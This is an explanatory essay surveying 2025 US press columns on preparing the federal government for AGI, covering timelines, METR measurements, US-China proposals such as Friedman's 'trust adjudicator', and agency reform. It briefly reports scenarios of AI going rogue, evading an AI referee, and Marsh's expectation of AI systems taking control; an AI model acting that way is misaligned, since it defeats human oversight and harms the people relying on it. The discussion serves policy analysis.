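# What 2025 newspaper and news-site columns proposed to prepare the US government for AGI

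## What the 2025 columns said and who wrote them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. In early 2025, the heads of several AI companies expected to build one within a few years. A few prominent American columnists took that forecast seriously, argued that the federal government was unprepared, and proposed or relayed ways to prepare it. The best-known columns were by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios and by Ezra Klein, Kevin Roose and Thomas Friedman of the New York Times. Their ideas included more capable federal agencies, AI experts in government, help for displaced workers, security at AI companies, and policy on chips and data centers. Friedman also wanted an agreement with China.

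### Terms

Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, gave Klein the above definition of AGI in an interview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed Klein's timing in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* but thought the definition reasonable. Other writers used the term more loosely. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* on June 16, 2025, VandeHei and Allen acknowledged that AGI has no strict definition and described it as independent thought and action at advanced human levels. Friedman had a more ambitious definition, a single system that matches the best human minds in every field and sees connections across all of them.

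The journalist Max Read objected that no agreed test could establish when AGI had arrived. Read pointed out that one of the few checkable definitions was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI and was based on about $100 billion in profits. Without an agreed definition, two columnists who both write "AGI by 2027" may be predicting different things, since a system that can do most office work and a system that outthinks every physicist could arrive years apart.

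Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that those companies use to train and run models. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. This includes much smaller failures, but journalists often reserve the word for the extreme case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, applied it to a hypothetical self-improving system that acts against people before they can contain it.

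### Washington in early 2025

Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he issued a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". VandeHei and Allen had described Trump that week as "full speed ahead" on AI, with technology executives helping to staff the government and taking prime seats at the inauguration. At least on speed, Trump differed less from Biden than he appeared to. Biden's senior officials had told VandeHei and Allen in private that they judged every move by whether it kept China from getting ahead, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that both administrations had acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies. Meanwhile the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was shrinking the agencies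 that would have to prepare for AGI. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* that the expectation of AGI was plausibly one of the justifications for those cuts.

### The columns, from January to October

VandeHei and Allen had been writing about AI in alarming terms since at least February 2024, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the money going into AI with the money that went into the atomic bomb. In 2025 they wrote more and more about the government.

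VandeHei and Allen based their January 18 column on a telephone interview with Jake Sullivan, who had three days left as Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan gave no date for AGI, but said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States came out ahead. He objected that private companies were developing AI beyond the reach of security clearances, whereas the government had been involved in developing atomic weapons, space technology and the early internet. He therefore wanted a new relationship between the government and the companies, but did not specify its form, saying it might mean regulation plus some public support, or "something more ambitious than that". He also urged Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping, as earlier leaders had done for nuclear weapons. VandeHei and Allen proposed no remedy of their own,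 but argued that a lead over China might not last, because other countries soon match any large advance and steal what they cannot work out for themselves.

Klein's interview with Buchanan followed on March 4, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) reports Klein telling listeners that people from the labs and from government kept coming forward to say AGI was about to arrive. According to Marcus, Klein said that AGI, perhaps the most transformative technology in history, was two to three years away. Klein argued that officials knew it was coming but the country was still unprepared, partly because nobody could say what preparing would involve.

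Much of the policy in the conversation came from Buchanan, or at least from the Biden administration: export controls on chips, large investments in infrastructure, and concern about how loosely people in the industry talked at San Francisco house parties. Buchanan also argued that safety rules had helped the early railroads rather than held them back. Klein was more interested in how government operates. He called it "slightly damning" that Biden's staff had not used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write memos, and raised the possibility that agencies might need to be taken apart and rebuilt for an age of AGI. Klein and the economist Tyler Cowen also discussed how the federal government might prepare in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, an interview for Conversations with Tyler.

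Roose's column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", appeared on March 14, ten days after the Buchanan interview. Roose gave the earliest date for AGI of anyone in the group, probably 2026 or 2027 and possibly 2025. The "we" in the headline plainly includes the federal government but is not limited to it.

Klein and Roose's timelines were at the short end of a wide range of forecasts. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) that April reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all expected AGI or something like it within a couple of years, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta thought it was at least five to ten years off. Marcus gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving within two to three years. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was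 unlikely to produce it. These were fair reasons in March 2025 not to be certain that AGI was close. Some of the evidence behind them is now out of date, since Marcus relied on the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 and on a model's failures at multiplying twenty-digit numbers. By April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic described their strongest coding models as now building themselves.

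VandeHei and Allen returned to the subject in late spring. In their May 28 column, they reported Amodei's forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and listed ideas for softening the blow. They gave no date for AGI, but charged that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it". On June 9 they wrote about how little the companies understand their own models, and said the government was "doing nothing to slow or police them". In their June 16 column, about losing control of such systems, they reported that the big companies thought AGI would arrive in about a year or soon after that, though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected it to take a little more than five years. They complained that no outside body with any power checked what the models could do.

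The bleakest column of the series ran in *Axios AM* on October 24, during a government shutdown. VandeHei and Allen (2025) wrote that companies were pursuing AI like a modern Manhattan Project while the government was "doing nothing to prepare Americans" for the shock to jobs and the economy. Their evidence was mostly about distribution. AI accounted for the vast majority of stock-market growth and private investment, but most Americans own little stock and no stake in private companies like OpenAI, and they were paying more for energy and finding entry-level jobs scarcer. They noted that Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else, were both warning that machines might take so many jobs that the country would have to pay people not to work. Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both foresaw a working-class revolt.

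VandeHei and Allen conceded that mass joblessness, superintelligence and pay for not working were all still hypothetical. They gave no date for AGI and proposed nothing. They expected AI to keep growing more powerful with little national preparation, because Trump wanted to win the race, Congress was indifferent or ineffective, and few politicians wanted to frighten voters. Their forecast held up on federal rules for at least six months. In their April 2026 column, they still complained that the federal government required "zero transparency" from AI companies.

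### Friedman's proposals for the United States and China

In a column written from Beijing, which the Oman Observer republished on March 26 as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), Friedman told Trump and Xi to meet at once and discuss AGI before tariffs or Taiwan. Friedman relied for timing on Roose and on Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, who expected a superintelligent machine probably before the end of Trump's term. Friedman asked the US and China to agree on a framework for building moral reasoning and usage controls into AI systems, to prevent criminals from using them destructively and the systems from going rogue on their own. The column also called for planning what people would do for work, but didn't propose a plan.

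Friedman's most distinctive argument is about trade. American officials distrusted TikTok because a Chinese company could gather data through it. Friedman reasoned that once AI is in every car, watch and medical implant, the United States and China will each distrust nearly everything the other makes, and trade will shrink to soybeans in one direction and soy sauce in the other. So the two governments would have a commercial reason to agree on standards even if neither cared about the other's safety.

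A later, longer column by Friedman, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, appeared after Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23 and supplied a mechanism. Friedman credited most of it to Mundie and called Mundie a partner in forming the thesis. Every AI-enabled system that the two countries built would contain a "trust adjudicator". Before the system acted, whether on a person's order or on its own initiative, the adjudicator would check the action against the written laws of the country concerned. Most countries' laws already forbid theft, fraud and murder. Where no law applied, the adjudicator would rely on widely shared moral beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life. Mundie and some colleagues had tested this moral check on a small scale by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries, and Mundie thought the results were promising.

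To reach this goal, the two governments would set up three working groups modeled on Soviet-American arms control. One would handle the technical side, one would draft laws, and one would bring in other countries. Anyone who wanted to trade with the zone or connect to its systems would have to comply.

The plan is more specific than anything else in these columns, so its gaps are easier to see. Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI. The referee would therefore be an AI system, and somebody would have to make sure that it judged soundly and that a cleverer system could not get around it. That is a large part of the problem the referee was supposed to solve. Friedman partly admits this when he says the machines may already be too smart for ethical controls. The comparison with arms control is also weak, as Friedman's own account shows, because a few states owned the nuclear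 weapons, whereas private companies all over the world make AI and some of them give it away. Excluding outsiders from trade might sway a government or a manufacturer, but it would do little to stop a person from downloading an open model and removing the referee.

In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025) wrote in November that the Trump administration was "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". He agreed with Friedman that neither the US nor China could deal with the risks alone.

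### Which pieces are in the group, and whose ideas they carried

In each piece, a regular columnist at a newspaper or news site connected AGI, or the upheaval the labs were forecasting, to a complaint about the federal government. The October column proposes no remedy but is included for its complaint. The selection draws heavily on Axios and the New York Times and includes nothing from Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times or The Economist, so it cannot show how common the view was in the press.

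Some guest writers and specialists were bolder. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for American investment in open-source AI as an answer to the Chinese company DeepSeek in a January op-ed in the Washington Post, according to Fortune (2025). In *You're not ready for the AI revolution*, a guest commentary in the Minnesota Star Tribune, Moses Bratrud (2025) wanted to stop the "intelligence explosion" if anyone could. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published on the legal site Lawfare, proposed that the two countries jointly back a single laboratory. Lawfare had published a forerunner of these columns in December 2024, *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, in which Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib asked whether the country would be ready for AGI.

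Most of the concrete proposals in these columns came from the people being interviewed, who had positions of their own. Amodei runs a frontier lab, Sullivan was days away from leaving the Biden administration when Axios published his interview, and Buchanan was a former adviser in that administration. The proposals were also similar to what Anthropic was already requesting. In March 2025 it asked the White House for government capacity to test models, stronger export controls, better security at the labs, 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, faster federal adoption of AI, and monitoring of its economic effects. In *AI #107*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "least you can do" agenda, since almost nothing on it except the export controls would cost the industry anything.

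| Column (2025) | Proposal | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, January 18 | New relationship between government and AI companies; US-China framework | Source: Sullivan |
| Klein, March 4 | Export controls on chips; infrastructure; tighter security around AI | Source: mainly Buchanan |
| Klein, March 4 | Agencies rebuilt for AGI and able to use AI | Columnist, as a line of questioning more than a plan |
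| Roose, March 14 | Getting ready for AGI, as a general demand | Columnist |
| Friedman, March | US-China agreement on values and controls built into AI; planning for work | Columnist |
| Axios, May 28 | Public warnings; help for workers in using AI; briefings or a joint committee for Congress; debate on retraining and sharing wealth | Sources: Anthropic and others, in the columnists' summary |
| Axios, May 28 | "Token tax" on AI companies' revenue | Source: Amodei |
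| Axios, June 16 | A way to detect dangerous capabilities before release; a kill switch | Columnists |
| Friedman, after July 23 | "Trust adjudicator" in every AI-enabled system; three US-China working groups | Source: Mundie, with Friedman's endorsement |
| VandeHei and Allen, October 24 | None | – |

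## The case for preparing early, and why it produced few specific policies

None of the columnists wrote the argument out step by step, but they all relied on something like this:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. If it does, it will have very large effects on the economy, national security and ordinary life.
3. The federal government is slow to pass laws, hire specialists and set up programs.
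4. So it has to start preparing before anyone knows in detail what AGI will require.

The more expensive a preparation is, the more likely AGI has to be to justify it. A one-in-ten chance of AGI might well justify hiring a few hundred specialists, who would be useful anyway. The same chance less clearly justifies restricting a major export or building power plants for data centers. The columnists rarely distinguished between cheap and expensive measures, which is the basis of much of the criticism they received.

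### How close was AGI?

Marcus rejected the claim about timing and thought Klein had accepted it on weak grounds. Klein mostly cited what people in industry and government had said, apart from one good experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that writes research reports. Marcus replied that AI companies need investors to believe AGI is near, because nothing else would justify their valuations, and that the companies had misled many officials who lacked technical training.

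Marcus also had a technical argument. An AGI would need to apply abstract ideas reliably to unfamiliar cases, reason with those ideas, keep track of individual people and things without making up facts about them, and understand complex sentences. He had listed the same requirements in a 2001 book. Because nobody had found a principled way to meet any of them in a quarter of a century, he thought researchers were very unlikely to meet them all in three years. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, after long and difficult work.

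The evidence since then has mostly gone against Marcus on speed. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks, largely in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

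The individual figures are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that it had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them instead of timing anyone. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite this uncertainty, Cotra had decided by March that a January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

Other kinds of forecast were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters on the same panel expected. AI reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI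 to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar awards. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of those in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Eric Schmidt had been one of the few people to predict such progress, in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd found that the company leaders' predictions were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months generally happened in six to 18 months. Marcus was right that they had a financial motive for saying AGI was near, but believing them and adding a year would have produced better predictions over this period than ignoring them for that reason.

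These results don't settle whether AGI is near, because most of them concern work that a computer can check. Buchanan's definition covers almost any cognitive task, and many of those tasks have no answer key. METR had started to test such tasks too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

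Data from inside the companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap widened between June and October.

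On the other side, there is evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this estimate as a reason to shorten their forecasts. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. All of them now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that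 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

AGI by Buchanan's definition had not arrived by December 2026. Roose's earliest date, 2025, had passed, but Klein's two to three years run until March 2028. The argument for preparing only requires that AGI *may* come within a few years, and the evidence for that is much better than it was when the columns appeared. The estimate of "almost zero chance" was too confident. Marcus's doubt about generality holds up better than the rest of his objection, because a model can be superb at mathematics and still be a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

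### How large would the effects be, and how fast?

Some of the most prominent skeptics of short timelines agree with the columnists that AI will have large effects, but disagree about how quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute a month after Roose's column, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate intelligent species. By November 2026 they expected AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change would limit how fast society changed.

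In their example, AI makes drug discovery much faster, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risks to participants. Kapoor and colleagues complain that many people stop once they have identified this bottleneck, instead of asking whether trials could be made faster, for example by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

The economic record up to late 2026 supports their view. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, even though OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. The two companies' AI capabilities and revenue had grown faster than nearly everyone expected. The wider economy could still change quickly if firms are still learning to use models that are only a few months old.

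If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the government has more time to deal with effects that depend on employers, hospitals or schools changing how they work. It doesn't have more time to prepare for threats such as cyberattacks, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for any institution to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues still call for serious reform of institutions, and they say that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, is the most neglected defense against AI risks. Klein's interest in rebuilding agencies is similar, so that part of the readiness agenda doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2028.

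For national security, by contrast, the size of AGI's effect depends on who gets it first. Buchanan told Klein that AGI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. Marcus thought the interview gave too little detail about how this would work, such as whether a six-month lead would become permanent, perhaps through a weapon nobody could copy, or would add a little to GDP. Marcus also noted that rivals had quickly matched most recent advances in language models. VandeHei and Allen had made much the same observation in January, but they did not conclude that the race mattered less. The value of a lead affects the case for chip controls more than for any other proposal, because the controls are meant to preserve one.

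### Why not wait?

The columnists took it as obvious that government was slow. Marsh was more specific in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project, writing that Congress had struggled to pass major legislation and that the committees most likely to handle AGI were large, overburdened and had no AI subcommittees. Marsh also thought that only a handful of people in all three branches of government understood what the AI companies were trying to do.

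Some measures can wait despite this slowness, but Marsh argues that officials should begin now with those that have long lead times. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, for example, each would want to know that the other's data centers were only running existing ones. Marsh proposes equipment that would restrict a data center in this way, but engineers would first have to invent it, and an agency would then need a few thousand vetted people to install it and inspect the sites. A government that waited until it wanted such an agreement would therefore be unable to check compliance. Delay also makes the job larger, because there are more chips to find each year and China makes more of its own.

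The columns hardly mention one risk of acting early, which is that a government that is slow to act is also slow to correct its mistakes. One reader in an online discussion of the Klein interview gave the example of supersonic flight. The United States banned it, which removed most of the reason to research quieter aircraft, and the ban stayed for decades. An early rule about AGI, based on a guess about how the technology would work, could last just as long. This is a reason to prefer early measures that are easy to reverse, such as hiring people or starting a research program.

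The AI Now Institute made the more basic objection that talk of AGI gave governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems were already affecting people. It thought AGI had become an argument that overrode all others. Its example was Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harms of data centers because he thought people would not cooperate to solve climate change anyway and AGI offered the best chance of solving it. The institute also argued that predictions about the future of work portray nurses, teachers and other workers as passive recipients of AI and leave out what they know about their own jobs.

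The institute found a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI, partly because officials feared that Japan would dominate the field, and failed to reach its own goals. The comparison is a fair warning about fear of a foreign rival, which was a large part of Washington's case for moving fast in 2025. It has been a poor prediction about the technology. The institute suggested that the initiative had relied on scaling up computing power and data, as the AI companies were doing again, but this time scaling has produced a great deal.

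The charge about present harms is harder to assess. The columnists were complaining about inaction, so it would be odd to accuse them of wanting it. The institute's claim is about how AGI talk affects governments, and it offers more examples of officials and executives reasoning this way than evidence that they would otherwise have acted. But attention is limited, and a two-hour hearing on superintelligence uses time that could go to questions about an algorithm that denies people benefits.

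A milder version came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank much more concerned with competition against China. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the absence of AGI from Trump's AI Action Plan. The commentary argued that the term had no clear definition and that the country lacked a thoughtful, evidence-based way of putting AI to use. It added that headlines about imminent upheaval mainly brought the labs more users, data and revenue.

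Both organizations would probably accept some of the columnists' proposals. An agency that hires people who understand AI can have them examine a benefits algorithm this year and a far more powerful model later. The objection is stronger against measures that make sense only if AGI is close.

### Klein's question and Buchanan's answer

Near the end of the March 4 interview, Klein said he was frustrated that everyone in conversations on AI policy agrees AGI is close and momentous, but when somebody asks what to do, "that's when things get a little hazy". By his account, the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, asking companies only to share safety data under voluntary arrangements. Yet the investor Marc Andreessen and others who wanted faster development had attacked it fiercely. Klein wondered whether the two sides disagreed about any actual policy. He also asked why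 nobody could explain what to do except control chips if AGI was so important, and whether people were failing to think creatively or it was too early.

Buchanan asked for some "intellectual humility": officials should understand what a measure will do, and why they want it, before they adopt it. He saw no contradiction in concluding from the trends that the technology was coming soon and still having no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, the government could do things that were likely to help whatever happened. His examples were chip controls, which would give the government more time, and new institutions such as the US AI Safety Institute, which would give the next administration something to build on. Trump's officials would have to make the harder decisions as the technology arrived.

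Marcus was delighted with Buchanan's answer, which he read as gentle resistance to Klein's certainty about when AGI would come. Klein then emailed to suggest that Marcus had misread it, and that Buchanan had been expressing uncertainty more about what to do than about the timing. Marcus added the correction to his post and said Klein might well be right, but still recommended humility about both.

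Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better, since Buchanan described someone who already believes that the technology "is coming pretty soon". An official who doubts that timing can reasonably wait for more evidence, but one who accepts it and doesn't know what to do has to find out quickly, by commissioning research, running exercises or asking the labs for information. Buchanan's answer included fewer such steps than one might expect from someone who had spent years on the problem.

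The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had once worked for Klein, responded in Understanding AI with an article titled *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Lee observed that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but asked what that would mean in practice. The question applies particularly to Roose's column, because an official could accept the column's whole argument that AGI is near and still not know which budget to change.

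Other readers objected to the tone. In the same online discussion, one argued that officials who really believed the claim would not be calmly wondering whether to do anything. The companies said they were about to build something that could upend the existing balance of power, and this reader thought the natural response was to ban the work or nationalize the labs. The reader was very skeptical that AGI was close, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 was enough to warrant drastic action.

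Another reader pointed out that part of the mismatch arose because Buchanan was describing an administration that no longer held power. That does not excuse the columnists, so the objection still applies to them. If AGI really was two or three years off and might be as important as they said, a list of modest administrative improvements seems a strangely small response. Buchanan would presumably reply that a drastic measure can make things worse. Nationalizing the labs, for example, would give a president control of the most powerful technology in the world, which is itself dangerous. That is a reason to be careful about drastic measures, but it does not show that the modest ones would be sufficient.

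### Which steps are good in most futures?

When Buchanan called chip controls "robustly good", he was using a common idea in planning under uncertainty. A planner writes down several plausible futures, works out what a policy would do in each, and prefers one that helps in most of them and does serious harm in none. A policy chosen because it would work best in the most likely future may be terrible if the forecast is wrong. Marsh applied a version of this test, which he called "scenario scrutiny", and reported that many proposals that looked good at first had confusing effects once he traced them through.

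Here is how it applies to two of the remedies, adding the future that Marcus expected to the ones that concerned Marsh:

| Possible future | AI experts in government | Export controls on chips |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes soon; the US and China race | Helps officials see what the labs are doing | Probably help, if a longer lead goes into safety |
| AGI comes soon; a US-China agreement is possible | Helps the US design and check an agreement | Could make an agreement more or less likely |
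| AGI comes much later, or from a different kind of AI | Helps with the AI already in use | Bring costs now for an uncertain benefit |

Building expertise in government passes this test easily. Marsh saw one possible harm, that better-informed officials might be more able to pass bad regulations or help a president take control of the industry. He considered this a minor risk, partly because he thought the United States was fairly resistant to coups and worried more about lab leaders gathering power in secret. Hiring experts is also cheap and fairly easy to reverse.

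Export controls do much less well, although they were Buchanan's leading example. The case for them is that the United States is ahead and could use a longer lead to work more on making AI safe. Marsh also thought the United States was more likely than China to use AGI wisely. But the controls could make an agreement with China either more or less likely. The prospect of losing the race might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if China already wants an agreement, the United States might decide that the controls let it win without one. Marsh could not tell which effect was larger, and people at the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether the controls were good or bad overall.

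Marcus separately objected that export controls and huge infrastructure investments rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near and that large language models would lead to it. If that assumption was wrong, the country would waste resources and fight over the wrong technology. He wanted the country to hedge by funding research into other kinds of AI, at a time when Trump was cutting American science. He was disappointed that Klein and Buchanan had barely discussed research. His proposal does well on the robustness test because basic research would be useful if language models stall, and some of it would be useful even if they don't.

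So the result depends on which futures the table includes and what the person filling it in wants. Buchanan and Marsh both applied the test correctly, but they had different goals. Buchanan mainly wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, and controls look good for that purpose in nearly every case where AGI arrives soon. Marsh wanted above all to make an agreement possible.

The columns contained so few specific policies partly because a proposal that names a country, a deadline or a type of model would be a mistake in some futures, whereas it is easy to show that knowing more about AI would be useful in any future. Marsh believed that AGI could come within a few years and was trying to list policies for it, but he was fully comfortable with only three: a joint select committee of Congress with a two-year life and the power to subpoena the heads of the labs, a register of who owns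 advanced chips and where they are, and the preparations for restricting data centers to existing models.

A policy can also pass the test and still be too weak. Marsh thought companies would most likely race one another with little government involvement, and that this would probably end with AI systems taking control. Committees and new hires can't prevent that directly. Marsh hoped that officials who understood the danger would go on to do something stronger, which is about the best answer available to the readers who found Buchanan too calm. This assumes there is time for both stages. Marsh intended the early steps for the next two or three years, the same period in which Klein expected AGI to arrive.

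## Making federal agencies able to act

Most of the preparation the columnists wanted would eventually fall to ordinary federal agencies, because they have to approve the drugs, issue the permits or pay the benefits. State capacity is a government's practical ability to hire, decide, build and carry out its decisions. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped start the US Digital Service, a White House technology team under President Obama, defined it in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) as the ability to achieve policy goals. In Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), she argued that a good outcome would not depend mainly on how much the government constrained its own use of AI.

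Klein came to AGI with a similar interest. His new book with Derek Thompson, *Abundance*, was about why American governments struggle to build housing, railways and clean energy. On March 7, 2025, three days after the Buchanan interview appeared, Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler how the federal government should prepare for AGI, and immediately suggested laying people off. In a blog post, *My excellent Conversation with Ezra Klein* (2025), Cowen explained that he had pushed Klein from a libertarian point of view because he thought it would make the conversation more interesting. But he also told Klein that parts of what the Trump administration was doing were necessary.

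### The bottleneck argument

Klein expected AI to begin by producing much more of something, which would then overwhelm a choke point somewhere in the system. He didn't set out a formal procedure, but his examples follow the same four steps:

1. Decide what the AI is for.
2. Work out where its output will pile up.
3. Make that part of the system bigger or faster.
4. Move staff there from work that has shrunk.

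The first step matters because nobody can say which jobs AI has made unnecessary until someone decides what the AI will do. Klein saw this as an everyday version of the alignment problem, and it was one reason he didn't believe DOGE was preparing the government for AGI. Cowen guessed that perhaps a fifth of the people at DOGE thought they were doing so.

Klein's main example was drug development. He expected that within five to ten years AI tools, including narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would design molecules much more likely to get through clinical trials. Researchers would then need more rats, monkeys and human volunteers, which he said were already extremely hard to get. During the pandemic, he said, scientists trying to make a vaccine against all coronaviruses spent much of their time looking for monkeys. Cowen accepted that the Food and Drug Administration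 (FDA) might need more people too, though he thought AI could evaluate some of the drugs.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is difficult. Suppose companies put 100 molecules a year into human trials, ten succeed, and the FDA has enough reviewers for twelve applications. If AI triples the success rate, the same trials produce 30 applications, and 18 of them have to wait at the FDA. If AI instead triples the number of molecules without improving their odds, animal labs and hospitals run short of capacity first, and extra FDA reviewers would have little to do. An AI reviewer might clear the FDA's queue without any hiring, as Cowen suggested, but it could not shorten the trials, which is the delay Kapoor and colleagues emphasized.

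In Klein's energy example, AI helps scientists discover better materials for solar panels and ways of drilling for geothermal heat. Some parts of the Department of Energy might then matter less, while the government's ability to issue permits would matter more, because even a well-designed geothermal plant can't be built without permission.

Speeding up permits is politically harder than buying laboratory animals. Much of the delay comes from public comment periods and from laws that let people sue to stop a project. Klein wants ordinary people to be able to object when a project will harm them. He also thinks the people who use these rights are unrepresentative, because lobbyists know how the comment system works and the future residents of an unbuilt apartment block don't show up to defend it. When Cowen asked which argument against his agenda troubled him most, Klein named this one and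 said he had no good answer.

The same reasoning applies when AI produces more of something harmful. Klein knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had recovered money for victims of financial scams. He expected AI to make scams much easier, so he thought the government should be hiring more investigators, but the administration was dismissing them.

An official could easily guess wrong about where work will pile up, so Klein cared less about the total number of federal employees than about whether the government could move people once it knew where they were needed. The drug example shows a limit to this, because a surplus clerk at one agency can't become a toxicologist at another. Moving staff would often mean dismissing one person and hiring someone with different skills, and federal rules make both slow.

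### Klein's and Pahlka's reforms

Klein called the civil service rules archaic and wanted managers to be able to hire and fire much more easily. He also wanted to give presidents back some of the power they once had to create, merge and close agencies, and to give individual officials more freedom to use their own judgment. He noted that the civilian workforce had stayed at about two million since the 1950s, and Cowen pointed out that the government now relied on consultants as well. Klein wanted to bring much of that work back inside the government.

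Pahlka's reason for doing so applies especially to AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* (2025), she complained that the government buys software the way it buys pencils and cars. An agency may spend five years writing requirements, put the contract out to bid, take delivery and consider the job finished. This works badly even for ordinary software, which somebody has to keep changing, and AI changes faster. Pahlka thought agencies would either have to learn to run such systems themselves or end up handing whole operations to contractors.

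Pahlka also suggested deciding what to cut by distinguishing an agency's "go energy", the people trying to get things done, from its "stop energy", the people whose job is to make sure nothing goes wrong. She said the team behind Direct File, the tax agency's free online filing system, had ten times as many people and rules holding it back. She wanted to keep some checks but thought the balance was badly wrong. She warned that a government that cuts staff without this kind of analysis will lose the go energy first.

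Cowen also asked Pahlka whether preparing for AGI just meant firing a lot of people. She gave the example of the workers who decide who qualifies for food stamps. They spend their days on paperwork, and if AI took that over, they could talk to the people they are supposed to help. Cowen replied that an AGI could listen to applicants too, on a huge scale, and might judge them more fairly. Pahlka admitted that the prospect of AGI was disrupting her thinking. But she still believed that there was valuable work the government wasn't doing at all, and that finding out which needs AI could meet would take a long time and many small tests.

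Money and technology don't necessarily help if the underlying process is bad. When Pahlka began working on food stamps in California in about 2012, the state had the second-lowest participation rate in the country. It had spent so much on its online application that officials could add every question anyone asked for, and the form ended up with 212 questions. Many applicants used library computers that cut them off after 30 minutes, before they could finish. Maine had spent far less and enrolled a much larger share of the people who qualified.

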